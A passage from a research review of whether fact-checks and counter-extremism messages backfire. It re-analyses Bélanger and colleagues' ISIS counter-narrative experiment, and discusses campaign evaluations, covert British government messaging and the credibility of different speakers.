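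The Iraq result also did not recur when Nyhan and Reifler tested the belief again in 2006. This time, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. *Processing political misinformation* recounts their suggestion that the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime. That explanation is possible, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no sign that corrections backfired more on claims that people considered important. They also point out that researchers have found worldview backfire only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones, which tends to happen when findings are due to chance.

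The largest test came from the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter. Their early draft, described by Poynter (2016), tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people and found backfire on only one, Iraq's weapons. That backfire disappeared with simpler wording. The final version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017; published in a journal in 2019), covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people in five experiments. They chose polarized issues on which they expected backfire and found none.

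Conservatives' beliefs moved significantly towards the facts on 83% of the issues, liberals' on 85% and moderates' on 96%, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Conservatives showed no significant response on the remaining issues, of which there were about nine. People who remember the 2010 article might well call these null effects backfire.

Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on a study which found that correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan now calls backfire "extremely rare in practice". He thinks false beliefs survive mainly because the effects of corrections fade, politicians keep repeating the claims, and corrections seldom reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article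 on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

### The dispute over science corrections

A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to challenge this optimism by concluding that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (October 2025) that this null result came from averaging two different things together. They give the average as 0.11 standard deviations across 75 studies, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Several other papers quote 0.19, which is also not clearly different from zero.

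In the mosque rumour example, the correction lowered hostility by 6 points, from 42 to 36, but the corrected group was still 6 points more hostile than people who had never heard the rumour. With a standard deviation of 20, the correction and persistence effects are both 0.3. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign and pooled it with correction, so the average here would be zero, even though the correction undid half the damage.

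Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend pooling correction and persistence effects. They wanted to know whether corrections eliminate false beliefs, which is a harder test than whether they reduce them. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so pooling let them use the rest. They also found signs that researchers were leaving weak effects of both kinds unpublished. The combined data looked more balanced, but the two biases push the average in opposite directions, so they could cancel out without either having gone away.

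The reply is also wrong that a negative average would signal backfire. If the correction had lowered hostility only from 42 to 38, it would still have helped, but the average would have been −0.1, with a correction effect of 0.2 and persistence of 0.4.

On its own, the correction effect in Chan and Albarracín's data was 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. This is the figure relevant to backfire, and it is clearly positive, though unpublished failures may have inflated it. Both sides accept that corrections reduce false beliefs but seldom remove them. They still disagree about how many later papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections don't work. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52, and Chan and Albarracín counted six.

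### Does repeating a false claim spread it?

Fear of familiarity backfire rests largely on an unpublished study by Skurnik and colleagues. Half an hour after reading a flyer of "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine, people misremembered many of the myths as facts, and they liked the vaccine less than people who hadn't seen the flyer. Communicators took this as a reason not to repeat a falsehood when correcting it.

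*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments, with 1,718 people in total, designed to make this effect as likely as possible. The researchers picked obscure claims so that the correction would be most people's first encounter with them. In the first experiment, the correction was just the claim with the word "FALSE" and a red cross, and people were tested a week later, when they would have forgotten more of the correction than of the claim. Results varied somewhat between experiments, but overall the corrections left people no more misled than a group that had seen neither claim nor correction.

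*Familiarity backfire effects?* (Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the effects of repetition and correction, using false stories about companies. Across five studies with 4,337 people, repeating a story made it more believable, but a fact-checking label usually cancelled the increase, and a clear label could more than cancel it. Repetition did not raise belief by more than the correction lowered it in any of the studies. However, corrections only partly repaired the damage to people's opinions of the companies. A counter-narrative might likewise persuade someone that an atrocity story is false without undoing the hostility the story created.

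The older evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. Nibat and colleagues list 15 earlier articles on familiarity backfire: six found it, seven didn't, and two had mixed results. Some of the six had no uncorrected group, so they could show that people misremembered myths as facts, but not that the corrections made matters worse. Another of the six, a vaccine study by Pluviano and colleagues, failed to replicate when *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated it with more reliable measures.

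Correcting a claim that people haven't seen may be riskier. Autry and Duarte found that some of these corrections backfired. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests that those corrections were odd enough to break the normal rules of conversation. If a stranger tells you that the mayor is not a thief, you may wonder why anyone thought so. That study didn't ask participants how odd they found the corrections, so the explanation remains a guess.

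### Conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories resemble extremist propaganda in that believers often expect official sources to lie. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* (*European Journal of Social Psychology*), the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz pooled 273 results from 56 samples totaling 27,996 people. The average intervention reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.16 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and 82% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

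Stasielowicz takes backfire more seriously than Nyhan does. He told Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs and that "a bad intervention can be worse than no intervention at all." An intervention could do harm in principle, but a few negative results don't prove that any did. If every intervention reduced belief by 0.16 standard deviations and each study had 100 people per group, about 13% of the studies would still find an increase by chance alone. Many of the real studies were too small to detect modest effects reliably. The results may also vary because some interventions are more effective than others. Checking a theory's specific claims tended to work better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism. To show that a particular approach backfires, researchers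 would need to replicate the harmful result.

### From ordinary participants to committed extremists

None of these samples consisted of committed extremists. A few may have taken part, but probably too few for a bad reaction among them to show in the averages.

Strong believers may not be a special case. Stasielowicz found that interventions worked slightly better in samples that started with moderate or high conspiracy belief. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no more backfire on claims that people believed strongly than on other claims. If backfire grew steadily with conviction, one might expect to see some sign of that increase in data like these.

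But Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared claims rather than people, so their result doesn't show how the strongest believers in a given claim responded to its correction. A strong opinion about the gender pay gap, another of their topics, is also not much like commitment to a movement that gives someone friends and a sense of purpose. The researchers advise fact-checkers not to withhold corrections from any group for fear of worldview backfire. The evidence supports that advice for the general public, but the advice goes beyond the evidence when applied to committed extremists. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they call for tests on groups such as people with strong anti-vaccination views.

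Most of this research also measures factual belief. A counter-narrative usually attempts more than a correction, since it may attack a movement's leaders, its morals or its account of history. Nyhan notes that even when corrections succeed, people's opinions on the issue sometimes stay the same, though findings on this vary.

The rarity of backfire in general samples is therefore only weak evidence that it is uncommon among extremists too. Stronger evidence has to come from people drawn to extremism, and Bélanger and colleagues are among the few who have tested counter-narratives with such people in mind.

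## Do counter-narratives backfire on people drawn to extremism?

The strongest claim that counter-narratives backfire comes from an experiment with American Muslims. In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) found that counter-narratives slightly reduced average support for the Islamic State (ISIS). But they also concluded that the messages increased support among the people most at risk, and advised policymakers to stop using counter-narratives against violent extremism.

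### The case for abandoning counter-narratives

Their argument runs as follows:

1. People at risk of radicalization tend to have a high need for closure, a wish for firm, unambiguous answers.
2. People with a high need for closure resist messages that challenge their beliefs.
3. This resistance makes them support the movement more than they would have without the message.
4. Counter-narratives therefore harm the people they most need to reach.

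Extremist movements offer clear goals, a strict structure and a world divided into good and evil, which should appeal to people who dislike ambiguity. Bélanger and colleagues cite research on people imprisoned for ties to ISIS or the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group. Prisoners with a higher need for closure supported suicide bombing and armed struggle more strongly.

But few people with a high need for closure are extremists, even if extremists tend to have that trait. Suppose that 1% of a population is drawn to a violent movement, and that the sixth of people with the highest need for closure are three times as likely as everyone else to be drawn to it. Only about 2% of that sixth would be drawn to the movement.

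The claim about resistance comes from a theory that people with a high need for closure "seize" on information that settles a question and then "freeze" on the answer. If so, they should resist a counter-narrative if they have decided that ISIS is right, but welcome it if they have decided that ISIS is evil. The theory therefore predicts resistance only among people who have a high need for closure and already sympathize with ISIS. The researchers measured need for closure before the experiment but not sympathy for ISIS, so they couldn't identify these people.

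The claim that people who resist a counter-narrative will come to support extremism more relies on reactance theory, but only a few reactance experiments, such as Zhao and Fink's, have shown people's attitudes moving in the opposite direction from the message.

### An experiment with 886 American Muslims

Bélanger and colleagues recruited 886 American Muslims through an online panel from the survey company Qualtrics. Participants first answered questions about their need for closure and how important religion was in their lives. The researchers then randomly assigned them to ten groups of about 89. Nine groups read a short counter-narrative, and the control group read a neutral text about political systems.

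Each of the nine counter-narratives paired one of three speakers (the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector) with one of three kinds of content. The social message described the destruction of schools and hospitals and the killing of women and children. The political message called the fighters arrogant opportunists who lie to and exploit people. The religious message quoted a verse of the Quran that likens killing one person to killing all of humanity. Each message ended by calling ISIS's violence unacceptable. The researchers modelled the texts on real campaigns.

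Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements such as "I would consider joining this group". The control group averaged 3.39 and the whole sample 3.03, so people who read a counter-narrative must have averaged about 2.99, roughly 0.4 points lower than the control group. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, the researchers report an overall coefficient of −0.107 (p = .043). The p-value means that if counter-narratives had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

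Political messages reduced support most, with a coefficient of −0.520. The coefficient for social messages was −0.369, just short of statistical significance, and for religious messages it was −0.223, which could easily be due to chance. Of the nine texts, only the defector's political message (by 0.79 points) and the imam's social message (by 0.49) did significantly better than the control text. The defector was also the most effective speaker overall.

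Worryingly, the greater people's need for closure, the less the messages reduced their support for ISIS (interaction coefficient 0.154; p = .005 in the paper's abstract and .003 in its main text). When the researchers tested the nine texts separately, this interaction was significant for all three religious messages and for the social messages from the imam and the defector, but for none of the three political messages. The researchers described the five significant results as boomerang effects.

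### The missing comparison

As in Nyhan and Reifler's equation, an interaction shows that some people responded differently from others, but not that the message backfired on anyone. To show backfire, the researchers needed to take people with a high need for closure and compare those who read a counter-narrative with those who read the control text.

Their follow-up tests instead measured whether, within each group, people who wanted more closure also supported ISIS more. In the groups that read the five messages, they usually did. In the control group, people who wanted more closure tended to support ISIS less, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

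The imam's social message shows why this matters. Its readers averaged 2.90, against 3.39 in the control group. Among its readers, support rose by 0.27 for each standard deviation of need for closure, while in the control group it fell by 0.17. For people one standard deviation above the average need for closure, that gives:

Message: 2.90 + 0.27 = 3.17

Control text: 3.39 − 0.17 = 3.22

By this calculation, people with a high need for closure were no more supportive of ISIS after a message that the researchers counted as backfiring than after the control text. Among people whose need for closure was one standard deviation below average, calculated support was 2.63 with the message and 3.56 with the control text. The interaction arose because the message greatly reduced support among people with a low need for closure.

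The calculation treats the slopes as points on the seven-point scale, which fits the paper's other figures. If they are in standard deviations instead, the message raised support among people with a high need for closure by about 0.2 points. With 89 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, so there is no detectable effect with either unit.

The same arithmetic suggests that the other four messages raised support among people with a high need for closure by 0.2 to 0.5 points, but each estimate is smaller than its margin of error. Among people with a low need for closure, these four messages reduced support by roughly 0.6 to 1 point.

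A similar calculation for all nine messages together gives a rise of about 0.14 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, for people one standard deviation above the average need for closure. For people one standard deviation below it, the result is a fall of about 0.9 points. In the model that includes the interaction, the coefficient for receiving a message is −0.112, which becomes −0.112 + 0.154 = 0.042 for the higher group and −0.112 − 0.154 = −0.266 for the lower group. The researchers appear to have standardized the message variable, whose original standard deviation was 0.3 because nine in ten people received a message, so dividing each coefficient by 0.3 converts it to points.

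These figures support the answer in the paper's full title, "Yes, but Not for Their Target Audience", better than they support its claim that counter-narratives speed up radicalization. The messages had no detectable effect on people with a high need for closure, but this doesn't show they are safe, because the margins of error allow for a rise of as much as a point after some messages. The data are in an online repository, so others should be able to make the direct comparison.

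The five significant results are also weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, because they all use the same control group. If the few people in that group with a high need for closure happened to dislike ISIS unusually strongly, every message would look harmful by comparison.

Such bad luck could produce the negative slope in the control group. If need for closure puts people at risk, control participants who wanted more closure should have supported ISIS more, but they supported it less. Need for closure may have been a poor marker of risk in this sample, which would undermine the claim that the messages harmed people at risk. Otherwise, the control group was unusual, which would undermine the evidence that the messages harmed anyone.

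### Who counted as at risk

The researchers measured need for closure with two statements, one about enjoying an orderly life and the other about disliking unpredictability. Many people who aren't drawn to extremism would agree with both. The average score was 5.11 out of 7.

Answers to the two statements correlated at .41. The standard formula for the reliability of a two-item score gives (2 × .41) ÷ (1 + .41), or about .58, so roughly two-fifths of the variation in scores was noise. This isn't a reason to dismiss the result, because such noise usually makes a real interaction harder to detect rather than creating a false one. But it does mean that many people with high scores had no unusual need for closure.

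The study also had few participants with a high need for closure. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 14 people in each group were more than a standard deviation above the average. The analysis fitted a straight line to everyone's scores, so its estimates for those participants depend partly on everyone else's answers.

The sample was odd. Almost half of the participants had completed a postgraduate degree, 69% were white and 5% were Arab. People who were more educated or further to the political right supported ISIS more. Support averaged 3.03 out of 7 on questions that included willingness to join, which would be alarming if it were real. It's more likely that some people answered carelessly or weren't who they claimed to be, since online panels typically reward people for completing surveys. Answers to the five ISIS questions were closely correlated, which makes purely random clicking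 unlikely but doesn't rule out people who gave much the same answer to everything.

Random assignment should have spread careless participants evenly across the groups, so they probably didn't create the interaction. But they make it hard to know whose reactions the experiment measured. Bélanger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was disproportionately white and highly educated, and call for replications with more diverse participants, for instance in France, Sweden, Belgium and Norway, which produced many foreign fighters. They don't comment on the high average support for ISIS.

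### Was it reactance?

The researchers attributed the interaction to reactance, but they didn't measure anger, counter-arguing or a sense of threatened freedom. Their results give some reason to doubt the explanation. The political message was the most effective and showed no significant interaction with need for closure, even though it told readers that the fighters would exploit "your weaknesses: loneliness, insecurity, or simple ignorance". Allen and colleagues found that insults could reverse people's attitudes, so one might have expected this message to do the most damage.

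Bélanger and colleagues suggest that learning about ISIS's selfish motives may disillusion people. The political messages may also have been no different from the others. Their interactions had p-values of .15, .25 and .37, so the researchers did not detect a difference between people with high and low need for closure, but one may still exist. The researchers report no test of whether the political interactions were smaller than the religious or social ones.

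### A later trial in the Middle East and North Africa

In 2023, Bélanger and colleagues published a trial of messages for Sunni Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa. According to *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024), one message group scored lower on Islamist extremism than the control group (p = .01), while another scored higher (p = .02). Both effects were small.

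The higher score meets the definition of backfire because the comparison group didn't get the message. However, it is an average for the whole group, so it doesn't show how people at risk reacted. Chance can also produce significant results in opposite directions when researchers compare two groups with a control group on several outcomes.

It is unclear whether reactance played any part. In their summary of the findings, Treacy and colleagues report that the second message group showed less reactance than the control group. If that was the group with higher extremism, the message backfired without provoking the resistance that the theory requires. Elsewhere in the review, they report lower reactance in one message group and higher reactance in the other.

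They rate the trial as low quality, partly because its procedures for recruiting and randomizing participants were unclear. The researchers also didn't measure extremism before the messages. Random assignment normally makes this unnecessary, but if the assignment went wrong, nobody can tell whether the groups differed from the start.

### What the Campbell review found, outcome by outcome

Carthy and colleagues wrote their review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. The review's average result is more hopeful than the ISIS experiment's. The table shows the results of the randomized trials in standard deviations, where negative numbers are improvements.

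| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All risk factors combined | −0.38 | −0.52 to −0.23 |
| Fear that another group is dangerous | −0.60 | −1.05 to −0.15 |
| Sense that another group threatens one's own group's values or interests | 0.34 | −1.16 to 1.85 |
| Hostility to another group | −0.36 | −0.48 to −0.24 |
| Favouritism towards one's own group (one study) | −0.90 | −1.49 to −0.30 |

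The wide interval for threatened values is largely due to one study, in which people watched film or television clips of Muslims helping non-Muslims. Scores moved in the wrong direction by 1.68 standard deviations on questions about whether most people look down on Muslims, but the viewers' own wish to keep their distance from Muslims decreased. The clips may have drawn viewers' attention to other people's prejudice without adding to their own.

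Seven studies without random assignment compared the same people before and after a counter-narrative, and the average improvement was only 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The type of message may also matter. The one randomized trial of inoculation found a fairly large improvement of 0.57 standard deviations, and later experiments such as Carthy and Sarma's also support that approach.

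The review's plain-language summary has a heading that reports "no effect" on violent intent, while the text below it calls the evidence inconclusive. The text is closer to the truth, because the review has only three results in this category and none shows whether a participant intended to commit violence. One came from a study of Americans' support for military action in Muslim countries, and the other two came from studies of agreement with right-wing and Islamist extremist statements.

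Many of the studies had little to do with recruitment to extremist movements. In one, white American students read newspaper stories about gentle or successful African Americans. In another, Israeli high-school students read about Poles who had helped Jews during the Second World War. Such studies provide useful evidence about prejudice, but little evidence about how someone who admires ISIS would respond to a counter-narrative.

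CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates ways of preventing crime, nonetheless labels counter-narratives "Effective" at reducing risk factors for violent radicalization, based on this one review. The website also gives the average effect as 0.23, which is the weak end of the review's confidence interval instead of its estimate. An official who reads only the label could easily think that counter-narratives prevent terrorism. Reading only the abstract of the ISIS experiment could leave the opposite impression, that they cause it.

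### What evaluations of real campaigns add

Most of the messages in the Campbell review existed only for research or had other purposes. Treacy and colleagues looked at campaigns that had reached the public or that their makers intended to release. They found 30 reports on 25 campaigns, and rated 21 of the reports low quality, eight moderate and one high. Only three of the evaluations tried to measure changes in attitudes to extremism directly, and none measured behaviour.

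Evaluations of counter-narratives often didn't include people drawn to extremism. In one evaluation of videos featuring ISIS defectors, no participant found terrorist groups appealing before watching. Their answers didn't change significantly afterward, yet the evaluators claimed success. Testing people who have no sympathy for a group can't show whether a message reduces sympathy. It could in principle show an increase, but these are probably the people least likely to have one.

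The high-quality evaluation was a trial of a radio drama in 132 villages in Burkina Faso. Bilali (2022), in *Fighting Violent Extremism With Narrative Intervention*, surveyed 2,904 people, some of whom had attended weekly listening sessions for 12 weeks. Listeners justified violence slightly less than people in villages without the sessions (1.42 against 1.47, p = .04) and were more willing to cooperate with the police (63.3% against 57.8%). Attitudes to extremism itself didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The trial showed no sign of backfire on average, but the benefits were small, and the participants lived in a region affected by extremism but weren't chosen because they sympathized with it.

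Two trials by RAND, an American research organization, had less reassuring results. *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* describes tests of a radio talk show in Nigeria and a social media campaign in Indonesia. In Nigeria, about 1,000 people tuned in to the show each week, while a similar number followed a Premier League football match. According to Treacy and colleagues, the show made listeners think it more important to be a role model but had few other effects, though it may have lowered the value they placed on diversity. In Indonesia, the campaign had significant negative effects on attitudes to living in separate communities and to judging people by appearance. However, some of the Indonesian data were false or questionable, and Treacy and colleagues rate both trials as low quality. Even if the campaigns did reduce tolerance, neither result shows that they increased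 support for violence.

One trial outside that review, *Countering Islamic Radicalization* (Armand et al., 2022), did measure behaviour. It tested a campaign by Islamic organizations with the central message that religion is not violence. Radio broadcasts made people less supportive of violence and of extreme social views. But they had no significant effect on antisocial behaviour overall, and the gap grew between how much people harmed Muslims and how much they harmed others.

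Campaigns can also do harm without changing the minds of the people who watch them. Say No to Terror, an Arabic-language campaign whose sponsors hid their identity, drew about 1.35 million YouTube views, but it also inspired 359 parody videos, which drew nearly 400,000. Another analysis found that YouTube's recommendations could take a viewer from counter-narrative videos, including ExitUSA's, to extremist material within two clicks. It used a blank profile, so real users may have seen different recommendations. An experiment that only measures people's opinions after they watch one video would miss both problems.

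Unpublished evaluations could change the answer. Reed, Glazzard and Treacy point out in *Do CVE counter-messaging campaigns work?* (CVE stands for countering violent extremism) that 25 campaigns must be a small fraction of those that governments and charities have run over nearly two decades. Either sponsors didn't evaluate most campaigns or they kept the results private. Sponsors whose campaigns backfired would have a reason to withhold the results.

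Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed 33 evaluations of prevention programmes of all kinds in *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Primary and Secondary Prevention Programs* (2022), and found that many never checked for negative outcomes. The harm they did find came mostly from programmes that singled out an ethnic or religious group or focused on surveillance. This suggests that a counter-narrative may also backfire because people object to being treated as suspects, more than to its argument.

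### Should senders stop?

Bélanger and colleagues are right that a good average result isn't enough. Suppose a message reaches 990 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of committing violence, and ten sympathizers who each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. If the message lowers the risk by 10% among the 990 and raises it by 10% among the sympathizers, the expected harm is about 100 times the expected benefit. With these invented numbers, even rare backfire would be a good reason to withdraw the message.

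But this reasoning works only if the message raises the risk among sympathizers, and neither the ISIS experiment nor the evaluations of campaigns has shown that. If the message instead lowered their risk by a tenth, it would be well worth sending on the same numbers. The evidence justifies testing messages on sympathizers before releasing them widely, but not abandoning counter-narratives.

The advice in the 2020 paper is inconsistent. Bélanger and colleagues tell practitioners to refrain from using counter-narratives, but in their conclusion they recommend using them "only after careful consideration". They also suggest aiming messages narrowly, or perhaps using one-to-one conversations, so that people sympathetic to extremism don't see them. That would prevent backfire among sympathizers, but the remaining audience would mostly be people who were never likely to join. Their results suggest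 the less drastic option of using political content and checking how people at risk respond to it.

*Government-Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism* (Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, 2025) is the plan for another Campbell review, which will assess the benefits of government campaigns and their harms, including unintended publicity for extremist groups and loss of trust in government. The results don't appear to be out yet. The review will exclude one-to-one messages, so it won't show how a sympathizer responds to someone who argues with them in private.

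## Who can be believed: governments, clerics, former extremists and mentors

In the ISIS experiment, the US government, an imam and a defector delivered the same three texts. Campaigners care a great deal about who speaks, because they expect sympathizers to dismiss anything from a source they don't trust. They look for source credibility, meaning how expert, trustworthy and well-meaning the audience believes the speaker to be.

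### Credibility and reactance

McCroskey's *Source Credibility Measures* sets out a standard questionnaire in which people rate a source from 1 to 7 on 18 pairs of opposites. Six pairs concern competence ("expert" or "inexpert"), six trustworthiness ("honest" or "dishonest") and six goodwill ("has my interests at heart" or doesn't). McCroskey warns researchers not to add the three scores. A sympathizer might give an intelligence officer 6 for competence, 3 for trustworthiness and 1 for goodwill, and give his own uncle 2, 3 and 5. Both total 10, which hides the fact that the sympathizer mainly doubts the officer's goodwill and his uncle's competence.

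Even a highly credible speaker can provoke reactance if the listener feels pushed. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) found this in a study that gave 130 students descriptions of four granola bars, then advice about one of them. When a participant in a shopping-mall taste test advised against one of the two best bars, 58.8% of students chose it anyway. When the advice came from *Health and Fitness* magazine, 92.9% did. If the students had simply disbelieved the magazine, they should have ignored its advice, as they seem to have ignored the taste tester's.

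The groups had only about 16 people each, and everyone received some advice, so this experiment can't show what students would have chosen without any. But two follow-ups, in which all the advice came from experts, also point to reactance. In one, 95% of students defied the advice if they thought they might receive the bar they chose, compared with 44.4% of those who expected a random bar. In the other, the expert seems to have provoked students with high trait reactance, 79.3% of whom chose the bar that the expert advised against. The expert seems to have persuaded low scorers, since only 35.7% of them chose the bar when the expert advised against it, compared with 62.5% when the expert recommended it.

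Being liked doesn't protect a speaker from reactance either. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found that customers committed to a brand reacted worse to its assertive advertisements than uncommitted customers did. A trusted imam or mentor who starts giving orders may provoke a similar reaction, although consumer advertising is very different from counter-radicalization.

### Does the messenger matter more than the message?

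Braddock and Horgan (2015) argue in *Towards a Guide for Constructing and Disseminating Counter-Narratives* that the content of a counter-narrative makes no difference unless the audience considers its source legitimate and trustworthy. Braddock and Morrison develop this argument in *Cultivating Trust and Perceptions of Source Credibility in Online Counternarratives*. These researchers warn that people who distrust a source may dismiss its message or even do the opposite of what it recommends.

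They argue largely from the role of trust in joining and leaving terrorist groups. A meta-analysis found thirteen reasons for leaving, and they link eight of these, including mistreatment and the group's hypocrisy, to a loss of trust. One of their examples is Omar Nasiri, a former al-Qaeda member. He had heard in training that Abu Hamza, a London-based operative, lost his hands to nitroglycerine, but later learned that Hamza claimed to have lost them defusing a landmine at the front.

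Such stories show that people leave when they stop trusting their group, but not that they must first trust an outsider. A recording of a leader stealing the group's money could damage members' trust no matter who leaked it.

Bélanger and colleagues tested speakers directly, and their results don't support the strong form of the claim. Support for ISIS was lower than in the control group by 0.426 points among people who read the defector's messages (p = .032), 0.370 with the imam (p = .064) and 0.313 with the US government (p = .078). Only the defector's result passes the usual test of significance, but he did only 0.113 points better than the government. With about 266 readers per speaker, the margin of error for that gap is about 0.26 points, so the defector could have been almost 0.4 points better than the government or 0.15 points worse. The gap between political and religious content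 was larger, at 0.297 points, just outside the same margin. Bélanger and colleagues conclude that content mattered more than source.

However, the speakers in the experiment differed only in a phrase such as "an Imam has said", with no face, voice or reputation attached, and the researchers didn't ask readers how credible they found each one. The results are good evidence that a label alone does little, but weaker evidence about the effect of a cleric whom the listener has known for years.

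The match between speaker and subject may matter more than either alone. The government did worst when it quoted the Quran, 0.73 points behind the defector's political message. But an imam's religious authority didn't obviously help. When the imam and the defector quoted the same verse, their messages had the same coefficient (−0.13), and neither differed detectably from the control text. The imam did best with the social message about wrecked schools and hospitals, a subject on which he had no special authority.

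### When a government signs its name

The US State Department struggled to convince Muslims of its goodwill long before ISIS. In 2002 it spent $15 million on "Shared Values", a campaign that profiled Muslims living contentedly in America. Some officials nicknamed it the "Happy Muslim" campaign. Richard LeBaron, the first director of the department's counterterrorism communications centre, thought such efforts had only convinced Muslims that the United States saw them as a problem.

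His successor, Alberto Fernandez, preferred to attack. The best-known product of "Think Again Turn Away" was a July 2014 video, "Welcome to ISIS Land", which invited recruits to learn "useful new skills" such as "crucifying and executing Muslims" and showed ISIS's own footage of its atrocities. It named the State Department only in the last frame. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *In a propaganda war against Islamic State* (2015), the video drew more than 844,000 views, and ISIS supporters answered with a parody, "Run Do Not Walk to U.S. Terrorist State". Rita Katz, whose company tracks terrorists online, said it would be better to do nothing. Patrick Skinner, a former CIA agent, said the campaign was backfiring.

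Nobody measured whether recruits believed the campaign. Fernandez said the critics had set an impossible standard, since no would-be terrorist was going to come forward and say that a video had changed his mind. He is right about that, but a randomized trial among sympathizers wouldn't have needed such a person. The centre instead pointed to death threats and to ISIS's attempts to get the centre's accounts shut down. Those show that the group disliked the campaign, but not that recruits believed it.

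The U.S. State Department's *DOT Performance Evaluation* (2015) counts posts, followers, likes and clicks for a single month. The campaign's Twitter account had 21,726 followers and had gained three. Stalled growth suggests that the account had stopped reaching new people, but doesn't show how it affected the people it had already reached.

Late in 2015, a panel of six outsiders, including marketing experts, spent three weeks reviewing US propaganda against ISIS. According to The Washington Post's *Panel casts doubt on U.S. propaganda efforts against ISIS* (2015), they doubted that the US government should be producing it openly at all, and favoured defectors' accounts and foreign partners. None of the six spoke Arabic or knew much about terrorist groups. Their conclusion was plausible, but they had not tested it on an audience.

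*Social media and counterterrorism strategy*, which examines a decade of State Department programmes, blames American foreign policy more than the messages for the programmes' failures. It argues that American actions abroad contradicted the online messages and confirmed the audience's belief that the United States was hypocritical, a problem that better messages couldn't fix. The government label did little harm in the ISIS experiment, but that doesn't refute this argument, because American Muslims who answer online surveys may trust the US government more than people in Pakistan did during the CIA's drone campaign.

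### When a government hides its name

Britain tried to avoid the problem by concealing the sender. The Home Office's Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) was modelled on a secretive anti-communist body from 1948, according to Middle East Eye. In May 2016 the *Guardian* reported that RICU often hid the government's role in messages for young Muslims, and that it privately described its work as running at "industrial pace and scale".

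RICU worked through Breakthrough Media, a private company. Middle East Eye's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* describes campaigns that Breakthrough orchestrated but that seemed to come from independent organizations. One was "Fightback Starts Here", which many people described as "Muslim-led". According to Statewatch's piece of the same title, some of the charities that fronted the campaigns didn't know about Breakthrough's government links.

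The firmest evidence is a Home Office document from March 2015, marked "Not for public discourse", that lists the campaign #MakingAStand as a "RICU Product", as Statewatch's *UK 'grassroots' anti-extremism campaign produced by Home Office* reports. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, Miller and Massoumi argued that such closeness to the Home Office undermined claims by two groups, Inspire and FAST, that they were independent. The campaign group CAGE published a longer list that includes #NotAnotherBrother and Imams Online, but this is weaker evidence because CAGE opposes the programme.

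The clearest account of what happens when hidden government funding is exposed concerns SuperSisters, a lifestyle site for young Muslim women funded by a different Home Office programme. Religion News Service's *Website aimed at British Muslim women funded by UK anti-extremism program* (2019) reports that readers and staff were angry when they found out. The site apologized for not being more open but said it had kept full control of its content, according to BBC News' *Muslim website defends Home Office funding*. That may well be true, but a reader who has just learned that the site kept quiet about its funding has less reason to believe it.

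Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after, so the size of the damage is unknown, and people can be angry with the Home Office without sympathizing with extremists. But the damage could easily spread to charities that took no money. If three of ten Muslim charities secretly take government money and a newspaper reveals this without naming them, readers have reason to doubt all ten.

The benefit of secrecy is unproven. In the ISIS experiment, the imam did only 0.057 points better than the US government, far less than the margin of error. If British audiences are similar, RICU risked its partners' reputations for very little benefit. If they distrust their government much more, secrecy would help more at first, but exposure would probably do more harm too.

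### Former extremists as speakers

Former extremists know a movement from the inside, and they show that people can leave. They might also be persuasive because, as research on politics suggests, people find speakers who criticize their own side more believable. But a man who has left a neo-Nazi group may no longer count as being on its side. Its members may call him a traitor, and everyone else may wonder whether he is speaking out for money or publicity.

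In *Don't Kill the Messenger*, Koehler, Clubb and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,082 British adults. All read the same warning about far-right recruitment, either with no source or attributed to a former right-wing extremist, a victim of far-right violence, a social worker or a police officer. They then rated how trustworthy, accurate, fair, complete and unbiased the information was.

The researchers combined these ratings into a score with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.92. The police officer scored highest, at 0.14, and the former extremist scored −0.08, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The speaker's identity explained only 1% of the variation in scores.

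Koehler and colleagues also conclude that former extremists lack credibility with the "far-right milieu", the audience they most need to reach. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the milieu consisted of people who scored high on ethnocentrism, a preference for one's own culture over others. The researchers measured it with three statements such as "I'm not really interested in the customs and values of other cultures", and the average answer was 2.35 out of 5. If the standard deviation was about 1, someone one standard deviation above average was only slightly past the middle of the scale. Such people may be unhappy about immigration, but few of them are likely to be extremists.

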